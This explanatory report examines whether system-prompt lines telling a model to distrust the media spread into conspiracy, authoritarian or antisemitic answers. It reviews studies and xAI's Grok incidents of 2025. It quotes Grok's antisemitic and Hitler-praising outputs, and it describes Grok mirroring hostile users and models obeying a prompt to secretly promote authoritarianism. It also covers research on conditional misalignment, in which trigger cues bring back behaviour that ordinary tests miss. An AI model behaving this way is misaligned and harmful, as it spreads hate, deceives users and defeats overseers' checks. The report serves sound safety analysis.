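Earlier experiments gave models a political role, which is a much stronger prompt than a line about sources. Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024), in *Behind the Screen*, gave a conspiracy questionnaire to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They repeated it 100 times in each role, and used a prompt designed to stop the models from refusing. The scores run from 1 to 5:

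| Role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 | 2.44 |
| Far left | 3.91 | 3.59 |
| Far right | 2.92 | 4.12 |

With no assigned role, both models scored close to the human average of 2.22 that Weber and colleagues cite for conspiracy belief. Assigning either a far-left or a far-right role raised the scores, roughly as the human research would predict. But GPT-3.5 scored higher in the far-left role, whereas GPT-4 scored higher in the far-right role, so the association between politics and conspiracy belief changed between two versions from the same company.

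These models are long out of date, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest, but GPT-4's results still show that a model can express suspicion without general conspiracy belief. With no assigned role, it scored 4.18 on statements about institutions suppressing information and only 1.41 on statements about hidden aliens. On a second questionnaire, it scored 93% for rational scepticism and 62% for conspiracy ideation. If strong suspicion always came with other conspiracy beliefs, these scores should have been much closer together.

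### Political roles and authoritarian answers

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) ran the same kind of experiment in *The Ethics Engine*, giving GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok standard scales of right-wing and left-wing authoritarianism. A short prompt before each statement assigned the model a position, such as being "an extremely conservative person in the US". Across the full study, they collected more than 10,000 answers and compared them with people's answers.

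In neutral conditions, the models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism. When the models played an extremely conservative role, these scores rose above realistic human levels, while their scores for left-wing authoritarianism fell below them. In the extremely liberal role, some models came close to the human level of left-wing authoritarianism, but results differed considerably between the three companies' models.

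The prompts named a political identity and didn't mention obedience, punishment or censorship, so in that sense the authoritarian answers were spillover. However, right-wing authoritarianism includes attachment to tradition, which is part of what many people mean by "conservative". The models also exaggerated the human pattern, as they did in the survey simulations of Bang and colleagues. They were told to play an "extremely conservative" person, and people can infer much less about someone from a single opinion about journalists than from that label.

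For a report, researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute and the University of Miami tested the effect of political articles instead of roles. According to NBC News' *ChatGPT can embrace authoritarian ideas after just one prompt, researchers say*, they gave GPT-5 an opinion article, then asked it to rate authoritarian statements. An article in favour of order and forceful leadership more than doubled GPT-5's agreement with right-wing authoritarian statements, such as the view that bad literature should be censored.

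The researchers also gave ChatGPT a left-wing article that argued for abolishing the police and capitalist governments. ChatGPT then agreed much more strongly that the rich should lose their belongings and that ending inequality matters more than free speech. This experiment comes closest to linking hostility towards institutions with authoritarian answers. But the article went far beyond distrust to set out a radical programme, and the questionnaire covered policies that a supporter of such a programme might favour.

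Joel Finkelstein, one of the report's lead authors, argues that flattery can't explain the results, because ChatGPT didn't mirror every psychological trait equally. But flattery could still explain them if a model mirrors political opinions more readily than other traits. Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who wasn't involved, noted that the sample was small and covered only one company's chatbot. OpenAI told NBC News that it expects answers to shift when a user pushes ChatGPT towards a viewpoint.

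In a further experiment, ChatGPT rated how hostile people with neutral expressions looked. Its ratings rose by 7.9% after the left-wing article and 9.3% after the right-wing one. The effect seems to have spread beyond politics, because judging a stranger's face is a different task from judging a political proposal. In this experiment, the extreme politics came before the suspicion, the reverse of the order in the popular argument.

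### Do questionnaire scores predict what a model writes?

Most of these experiments rely on ratings from fixed scales, and such ratings can be a poor guide to ordinary use. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, measured authoritarianism in 17 models in four ways:

- **Fixed ratings.** The model rated statements from 15 psychological questionnaires.
- **Open answers.** The model discussed the same statements in its own words, and three other models judged its position.
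- **Fictional situations.** The model chose one of five ways to act.
- **Realistic tasks.** The model wrote ordinary political texts, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia, and another model looked for authoritarian views in them.

They then correlated the first three measures with the fourth across 14 models:

| Measure | Correlation with realistic tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
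| Fictional situations | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Fixed ratings | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |

The intervals are wide because there were few models. Even so, fixed ratings did not usefully predict which models would write authoritarian texts. All the models in this comparison agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but in realistic tasks each wrote authoritarian texts less than 8% of the time. The high scores that Corso and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same models would promote a conspiracy theory in an essay or a conversation.

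Open answers bring their own difficulty, because somebody has to judge them. The three judging models had to agree before Einwiller and colleagues counted an answer as authoritarian. This strict rule caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers in a hand-checked sample, and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for both errors. If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, for example, the estimated true rate is:

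(0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.20

So the true rate would be twice what the judges reported. A test for antisemitic answers would need a similar correction, especially if the judges miss polite or indirect antisemitism.

Psychologists find that people's authoritarian answers separate fairly neatly into submission, aggression and conventionalism. Einwiller and colleagues also found that the models' answers fit this structure poorly, although open answers fit somewhat better than fixed ratings. A model that can describe how attitudes are related in people doesn't necessarily give answers that follow the same pattern.

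The final test used a system prompt that told the models to secretly promote authoritarian views. Agreement with authoritarian statements rose substantially in 15 of the 17 models, and most moved from overall disagreement to overall agreement. Authoritarian content also increased sharply in the realistic tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to follow the prompt, and YandexGPT 5 showed no detectable change.

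The models were obeying a direct order, so this result can't show that distrust brings authoritarianism with it. It does show that a system prompt can overcome most models' restraints. So if a milder prompt about the media has no such effect, that isn't because system prompts are too weak to produce it.

### Antisemitism in longer conversations

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots and AI companions with prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each topic, the simulated user went through three phases: early contact with extremist ideas, reinforcement of existing beliefs, and movement towards harmful action. The researchers coded about 1,800 responses for type of reply, severity of risk and kind of harm.

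The choice of chatbot mattered more than what the user wrote. Arya, Gab.ai's chatbot, gave high-risk responses to 162 of 180 prompts, while about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems was high-risk. More than half of the mainstream models' replies challenged or redirected the user. The level of risk stayed broadly stable as the prompts moved from early exposure towards action.

Higher-risk responses most often validated a conspiracy theory, and fewer openly encouraged violence. A model may therefore reach the third of the four outcomes, agreement with conspiracy claims, more easily than the most severe ones. Many answers corrected the user but also validated some of the user's view, so it helps to read whole answers.

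Risk increased during the conversations. The average score for mainstream models rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Corso and colleagues tested one statement at a time, and Hagar asked one question per session, so neither experiment could detect such a gradual change.

These conversations still don't isolate the effect of distrust, because the simulated users brought up extremist ideas themselves. The comparison also can't explain Arya's behaviour, because Dukić and colleagues compared finished products that differed in training, system prompts and purpose.

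### The test that is missing

The available experiments cover different parts of the question:

| Study | What the prompt contained | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | Lists of conspiracy beliefs | Predicted conspiracy belief |
| Hagar | A user's distrust and election theory | Choice of sources |
| Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos | Political identities | Authoritarian answers |
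| Einwiller and colleagues | An order to promote authoritarianism | Authoritarian answers and texts |
| Dukić and colleagues | Extremist conversations | Harmful responses, including antisemitism |

A direct test would compare the same model's answers to questions about Jews, courts and strong leaders under four system prompts: one with a line telling it to assume that the media are biased, one with a line telling it to check every source, one with an irrelevant line, and one with no extra line. The model would have no search results, since those could change its answers. If antisemitic or authoritarian answers became more common only with the line about media bias, that would be evidence that telling the model to distrust the media also made it more extremist.

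Such a test would have to be large, because a well-trained model should rarely give these answers. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's answers are antisemitic without the instruction and 1% with it. Researchers would need about 4,700 answers for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Hagar's experiment had 300 answers for each note, so even at the higher rate only about three would be antisemitic, too few to distinguish a doubling from chance.

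## Did distrust of the media cause Grok's antisemitic posts?

Distrust of the media was probably not the main cause of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, but it may have contributed. Grok's prompt told it not to defer to the media, but xAI blamed three other instructions, which told it to reflect the tone of a post, to reply like a human and not to fear giving offence. However, xAI has not published the tests behind this conclusion, and an earlier incident, in May, fits the distrust explanation better.

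### May 2025: doubts about the Holocaust

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X, which replies publicly when users tag it. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the targets of organised killing, in answers to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about murdered farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI called the change "unauthorized". The new prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). That instruction is enough to explain why Grok kept raising the subject, so we can learn little from these replies about the effects of distrust.

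Around the same time, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. It attributed the figure to "mainstream sources" and wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because numbers could be manipulated for political ends. Czopek calls this unfounded Holocaust denialism.

The distrust is visible in Grok's answer about the Holocaust death toll. A model told to distrust whatever mainstream sources report will also cast doubt on the death toll, because they report it. It can produce antisemitic content just by following a blunt rule about sources too literally, without taking on an extremist persona or having learned that distrustful people tend to be antisemitic.

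It's less clear that Grok had such a rule. The Independent quotes Grok's explanation that an unauthorised change had caused it to "question mainstream narratives". Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what was supposedly the text of the change. But chatbots often invent such details, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting Grok in particular on this. xAI did not say whether the change had anything to do with the Holocaust reply.

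The prompts that xAI published after the incident are better evidence. The company restored the previous prompt and began posting its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, and included the warning not to defer to mainstream authority or media. The sceptical line was therefore probably in use both before and after the unauthorised change. By 21 May, The Decoder found that Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. If the line was still in place, it did not reliably lead to Holocaust denial. The unauthorised change may have caused the earlier denial, or the denial may have been a rare reply that users happened to notice.

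### The posts of 8 July

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the X account's prompt contained two new instructions, whose exact wording the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) gives:

- "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." A further sentence told Grok that it needn't mention this assumption.
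- Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were "well substantiated".

The first reported effect was a tilt to the right. Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new prompt explained the tilt. This could be source substitution, since a model that discounts newspapers might well cite a think tank instead, but one answer can't establish that.

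The posts on 8 July were far worse. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described camps as an effective measure. The name "MechaHitler" comes from a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

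Some users were trying to get Grok to write antisemitic posts. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape stories. The rape stories suggest that Grok had become less restrained in general, because neither distrust of the media nor antisemitism would lead a model to write them.

xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that day and stopped the account from posting text. It also said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

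### What did xAI blame?

xAI apologised late on 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said the cause was an update to the software around the model, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally added a set of old, retired instructions to the prompt. xAI switched the account off at 3:13 pm the next day, about 16 hours later.

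The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, including the retired instructions. Those instructions described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology, and told it to leave out links and citations. They also included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media."

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove part of a system to see what changes. It identified three lines as responsible:

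- A description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and as telling it like it is.
- An instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect these in the response.
- An instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had said.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to engage users. In particular, Grok gave priority to fitting in with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused.

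xAI's list of what caused the posts is the most direct evidence about the role of distrust, because it omits a line in the retired instructions about not deferring to the media. But xAI published no figures, so outsiders can't check how much difference each line made. The company also had a reason not to blame that line, since its owner had publicly demanded less deference to the media.

Ablations can also miss a cause if two lines do the same job. On 8 July the prompt apparently contained both the retired sceptical line and the newer one about media bias. Suppose that either was enough, together with the tone-matching line, to make Grok produce antisemitic replies in hostile threads. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

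| Prompt | Antisemitic replies in hostile threads |
|---|---|
| All lines | 10% |
| Without the sceptical line | 10% |
| Without the media-bias line | 10% |
| Without either | 2% |

Removing one line at a time would make both lines seem harmless, although together they account for most of the problem. xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included removing lines in combination, but its statement doesn't describe them.

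The timing gives xAI's account some support. If NPR is right that the two July lines were added on Sunday 6 July, they were in use for about a day before the retired instructions were added back. The flood of posts praising Hitler came only after that. If the media-bias line had been enough to cause those posts by itself, similar ones should have appeared on 6 and 7 July.

Before the posts about Hitler, users shared an exchange in which Grok, answering leading questions, said that Jewish executives dominated the major film studios and that critics considered their influence subversive. If the exchange took place before 11 pm on 7 July, the retired instructions can't explain it, and the two published lines become more likely causes. It would still be impossible to tell which of the two lines was responsible, especially as their effects might compound.

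### Which lines stayed in use?

Willison first guessed that the two published July lines were "the root of the problem", then added an update when xAI blamed other lines. He points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The repository therefore can't show that Grok received only the published lines.

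The history is also confusing because xAI used separate prompts for the X account and for Grok 4, the new model it released on 9 July. This is what happened to the main lines:

| Instruction | Blamed by xAI? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media | No | Used in May; accidentally restored on 7 July; deleted with the other retired lines |
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | No | Added by 6 July; present in Grok 4's prompt at launch; soon extended to X users |
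| Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims | No | Added by 6 July; deleted from the X account's prompt on 8 July; present in Grok 4's prompt; restored on 15 July |
| Do not be afraid to offend | Yes | Accidentally restored on 7 July; deleted |
| Reflect the tone of the post | Yes | Accidentally restored on 7 July; deleted |
| Reply like a human and be engaging | Yes | Accidentally restored on 7 July; deleted |

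Accounts differ on whether the media-bias line remained in the X account's prompt after 8 July. NPR mentions only the deletion of the line on politically incorrect claims, but The Decoder seems to say that xAI deleted both. The evidence for Grok 4's prompt is clearer. A forum thread, *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, quotes the media-bias line from the launch prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the launch prompt also permitted Grok to be politically incorrect. According to a copy of the prompt titled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), xAI had widened the media-bias line to cover "media and X users" by 13 July.

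If Grok 4 had the media-bias line in its prompt for weeks without producing anything like the posts of 8 July, the line isn't normally enough on its own to cause such posts. The same reasoning would apply to the published line about politically incorrect claims, which was also in Grok 4's prompt.

This argument has several weaknesses. Grok 4 was a different model, and better training could have made it more resistant to the same line. xAI had also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, which could hide the problem without removing its cause. The line's wording also changed within days, and a model told to distrust newspapers but not X may rely on X more than one told to distrust both. The line could also have contributed to the posts without being enough to cause them on its own.

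### Other possible causes

On 8 July, Grok's instructions included two lines that gave it permission to offend, the published one on politically incorrect claims and the retired one on offending people. Both match the posts more closely than an instruction to distrust the media does. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, and that turning up political incorrectness brings "a flood of politically incorrect posts". The published line required claims to be well substantiated, and claims about Jewish surnames are not. Grok either did not follow that condition or treated memes and posts as substantiation.

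Grok may have been mimicking hostile users. Musk said on 9 July that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The tone-matching line would make this worse in a public thread, because each hateful post becomes part of the text Grok must adapt to. Grok's replies then join the thread and give the next user something more extreme to build on. However, Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, so hostile users can't have directly caused those.

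Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots that take in live information from the internet carry more risk. He compared Grok to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users baited into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. xAI's statement also said that the retired code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". If Grok replaced newspapers with X, that would be a form of source substitution, but it was instructed to omit citations, so it is hard to tell which sources it relied on.

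Grok 4 soon had a clear retrieval failure. Willison reports that, according to xAI, Grok 4 searched the internet when users asked for its surname, because it doesn't have one. The searches returned the "MechaHitler" meme and led to what xAI called "undesirable results". A chatbot can therefore repeat a Nazi name from search results without any change in its attitudes.

To stop Grok from calling itself Hitler, xAI told it that on questions about its own identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". The effect of an instruction to distrust sources therefore depends on which sources it rules out and what the model uses instead.

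In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University argues that an undisclosed change in training would explain the posts better than the line deleted from Grok's published prompt. But Messing spoke before xAI disclosed the retired instructions, so the comparison considered only that line. Messing also thinks that user baiting explains only some of the posts, and says that a company should prevent hate speech through post-training or a separate detection model rather than rely on a prompt.

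There were other reasons to suspect Grok's training. In June, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. Their replies included false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training on such material might produce emergent misalignment, the possibility behind Cooper's interpretation. But nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained Grok on the replies before 8 July.

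An earlier incident also suggests that the prompt isn't xAI's only way to control Grok's answers. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it, but The Decoder reports that Grok still gave softer answers about the two men in tests that April, and suggests further fine-tuning as one possible reason.

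The case against a sudden training change is stronger, however. xAI says the problem was independent of the underlying model and affected no other service using Grok. If new weights had made the model antisemitic, similar answers should have appeared in the private chat service, provided it used the same weights.

Training and prompts can also work together. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, arguing that a small change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, this would show a looser approach to safety at xAI. Bicking may have overstated how resistant other models are, since most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested obeyed a prompt to promote authoritarian views. But that prompt was a direct order, and none of the known lines in Grok's prompt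 told it to promote Nazism. A well-trained model should have been able to follow those lines and still refuse to praise Hitler.

Grok most likely made the antisemitic posts because it had permission to offend, was under pressure to match hostile users, and had weak restraints. The lines telling it to distrust the media may have made it easier for Grok to dismiss reliable evidence against what those users were saying, but they do not explain why it called for violence.

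### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* ran the most systematic test of how the prompts affected Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters asked the questions through Grok's programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

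This design is useful because it changes only the prompt, but that also limits what the test can show. If xAI had retrained the model in the meantime, using an old prompt would not restore the old weights. The published prompt history also omits the line about offending people, so a prompt from it can't recreate the account as it was on 8 July.

When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May. Under the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents, although NPR notes that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly. The May answer was too sceptical, because good statistics existed, while the July answer was false and suited one side. The change is consistent with a shift from withholding belief to presuming bias, but the July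 prompt also permitted Grok to be politically incorrect, so we can't attribute the change to distrust alone.

Combining the published accounts of the test gives a rough sequence:

| Prompt | Main reported change | Effect on Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 July | Media-bias line and permission to be politically incorrect added | Further to the right |
| First update after the posts of 8 July | Permission removed | Significantly to the left |
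| 11 July | More independence, and less trust in "secondary sources like the mainstream media" | To the right again |
| 15 July | Earlier prompt with the permission restored | Not reported |

heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the shift to the left. If the media-bias line was still in the prompt then, the permission to be politically incorrect must have caused much of the earlier shift to the right.

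The prompt of 11 July is better evidence that distrust has an effect. It told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and the answers moved right although xAI had not yet restored the permission. On 8 July, Grok had said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but with the new prompt it dismissed this as "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Hagar also found that a note about distrusting the media moved citations to the right. However, the 11 July update also told Grok to be more independent, which could have contributed to the shift in its answers.

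By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The gap between subjects had also widened, according to heise.

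Grok's answers about taxes moved to the right but its answers about discrimination didn't, which is evidence against the theory that the prompts activated a single cluster of right-wing attitudes. A libertarian persona would only partly explain the results. It would account for the answers on abortion, because libertarians want personal freedom as well as a smaller state, but not for Grok's insistence that there are only two genders. It also fits poorly with the answers about discrimination, since libertarians are often sceptical of laws against it. The cluster theory would also be less alarming if the persona were libertarian, because that would be no reason to expect praise for Hitler.

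The reported results don't cover attitudes to Jews, so they can't rule out a narrower link between distrust and antisemitism. They do suggest that even a deliberate attempt to change Grok's politics had uneven effects.

The *Times* also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests the public version's slant came largely from its prompt, though a model can give neutral answers to survey questions and still be easy to prompt into extremist statements.

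### How later versions have behaved

Studies from 2026 don't find that later versions of Grok hold a consistent set of right-wing views. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned towards treating climate change as urgent, though sometimes slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did. Both models were also less willing to accommodate a pro-Russian position when the prompts came from fixed templates than when a language model wrote them.

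Grok still seems unusually responsive to its users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave chatbots conversations about abortion with users of different political identities, then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns matched the political identity the user had shown when discussing abortion. Grok apparently inferred the user's views on guns from their views on abortion. This fits the idea that mimicry played a large part in Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, when neo-Nazi accounts were goading it.

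The same audit compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When first asked about abortion, and when first pressed to choose, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers. Grok 4.3 was more likely to answer conservatives, and its positions had changed considerably. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended these changes or they were a side effect of training.

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia describe Governor Mike DeWine signing an Ohio abortion law. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, whereas Grokipedia introduces DeWine as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text assigned a probability close to 100% that the Grokipedia sentence was written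 by someone who supports conservatives. That probability doesn't measure how extreme the sentence is, and many mainstream conservatives would describe DeWine the same way.

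## How can a model be told to question sources without becoming extremist?

Telling a model how to check a claim is probably safer than telling it whom to distrust. No study found so far compares the two, so this advice rests on indirect evidence. Developers can also limit spillover into other behaviour during training, but the best-known method sometimes hides the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it.

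### Naming a suspect or describing a check

Either of these lines could go in a system prompt:

- **Naming a suspect:** "Assume that mainstream media reports are biased."
- **Describing a check:** "Before you state a disputed claim as fact, look for the original document and for independent confirmation. Apply the same standard to every outlet."

Suppose a viral post claims that officials threw away 3,000 ballots, while a newspaper reports that none are missing. A model that assumes media bias discounts the newspaper's report and is left with only the post. If the model is told to check claims instead, it looks for the county's own count of ballots and asks what evidence the post offers. These checks should also reveal whether the newspaper is wrong.

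Confirmation has to be independent because outlets copy one another. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. If two journalists investigate separately and both report the claim, the odds that it is true rise 16-fold, but they rise only fourfold if the second journalist just copied the first.

Real prompts often mix the two approaches. According to The Decoder, Grok 4's prompt included both an instruction to use sources from all sides and a warning about media bias. A later fix, quoted by Willison, called for "independent analysis", which doesn't single out the media for distrust but doesn't describe a check either.

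The instruction to check claims has its own risks. In May 2025, a Grok reply questioned the Holocaust death toll and called for "primary evidence", although archives hold a great deal of it. A model without a search tool can't look up documents, and might treat everything it can't check as doubtful. The instruction should therefore tell the model to rely on well-established findings when it can't check them, unless it has specific evidence against them. Original documents can also mislead, since a police report or a company filing may serve its author's interests.

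### What each mechanism predicts

The four possible mechanisms of spillover give different reasons to prefer the checking line:

| Mechanism | "Assume the media are biased" | "Check every claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the speaker | The model writes more like a partisan or conspiracy believer | The model writes more like an editor or archivist |
| Source substitution | More fringe sources where they contradict the press | Fewer fringe sources, if the model can search |
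| Matching the user | Answers suited to people who dislike the press | Little change, because the line suggests no particular audience |
| Relaxed caution | Little change | Little change |

No one has tested these predictions by comparing the two lines. The human evidence mildly favours the checking line, because open-minded people tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories, but that link seemed to be reversed in the models that Corso and colleagues tested. "Do your own research" is a popular slogan among conspiracy believers, so a vague call to think independently might suggest that the speaker is one. Concrete steps are less likely to do so.

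The closest existing test looked at political neutrality. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and that more users trusted the result. But users can trust a neutral-sounding answer that relies on bad sources.

### What AI companies publish

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be accurate on political topics, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit these aims, and it repeats the aims in Claude's system prompt. They cover how to treat arguments, but not how to choose between sources.

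Anthropic tested the result by giving six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic but from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the six, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Grok got its score with its system prompt in place, four months after the antisemitic posts. xAI may have fixed the problem by then, but if it hadn't, this test could easily have missed the problem, because a model that helped the left and the right equally well with their conspiracy theories could still get a high score.

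OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but requires the model's reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. The company's test penalises "user escalation", defined as repeating and amplifying the user's political stance. OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The test left out web search, so it would not detect the changes in citations that Hagar found.

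These defaults don't apply to every product built on a model. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above developers' and developers' above users', but it lets developers override most of its guidelines within fixed limits. So a developer could probably still add an instruction about media bias.

### Explaining unusual training data to the model

A developer might want to fine-tune a model on criticism of the press without making it suspicious of everyone. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a method for this kind of problem:

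1. Add a system prompt to the training examples that openly asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
3. Remove the prompt before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in capitalised English once the prompt was removed. They argue that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits.

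The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly lowered misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code failed to prevent the misalignment, so what the prompt describes matters.

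By analogy, a developer could add "You distrust everyone in power" to examples of media criticism, then remove it. This, too, is untested.

### When the misalignment returns

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such methods can make a model look safe in ordinary tests while leaving it misaligned in particular contexts. They call this conditional misalignment. Three of their experiments show the pattern:

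| Training | Unwanted answers in ordinary tests | Cue that brought them back | Unwanted answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous seafood dishes | 0% | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | Classroom wording | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, with an inoculation prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten models | The same prompt | Nearly 100% |

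In the last row, the unwanted answer is the model saying its name is Hitler. Models trained on insecure code also kept traces of misalignment after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the recipe experiment in a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but something like stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A company would be unlikely to discover this behavior unless it already knew about the seafood recipes.

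The cues that trigger a persona can also be hard to guess. Researchers inoculated the Hitler models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", but telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought back the Hitler persona. With a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt had this effect. A developer therefore can't assume that forbidding a persona will suppress it.

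Dubiński and colleagues tested a system prompt that combined, almost word for word, two of the Grok prompt lines xAI had blamed, one on giving offence and one on reflecting a post's tone. On the usual eight questions, the prompt produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1, but it produced especially high rates in versions trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment in those versions.

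So the same line can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, depending on how each was trained. This is some evidence that Grok's training contributed to its posts. But it doesn't show that the two lines are harmless, because none of the eight questions contained a hostile thread for the model to match.

Some forms of training left less misalignment. Under the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in a different model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic uses such reasoning and reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training, but its tests didn't include the inoculation prompt.

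Newer variants try to narrow the triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples various other prompts, including ones that negate it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small model add-on that already produces the trait. The basic version strongly suppressed the trait, but the model also learned less of what it was meant to.

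### Monitoring activity inside the model

Developers can also look for a change of persona before it shows in the answers. One method compares a model's internal activations on examples with and without a trait, such as malice. The difference is a direction called a persona vector, and researchers can measure how far new activations point along it. A developer could compare this measurement on the same questions with and without a line about media bias in the prompt.

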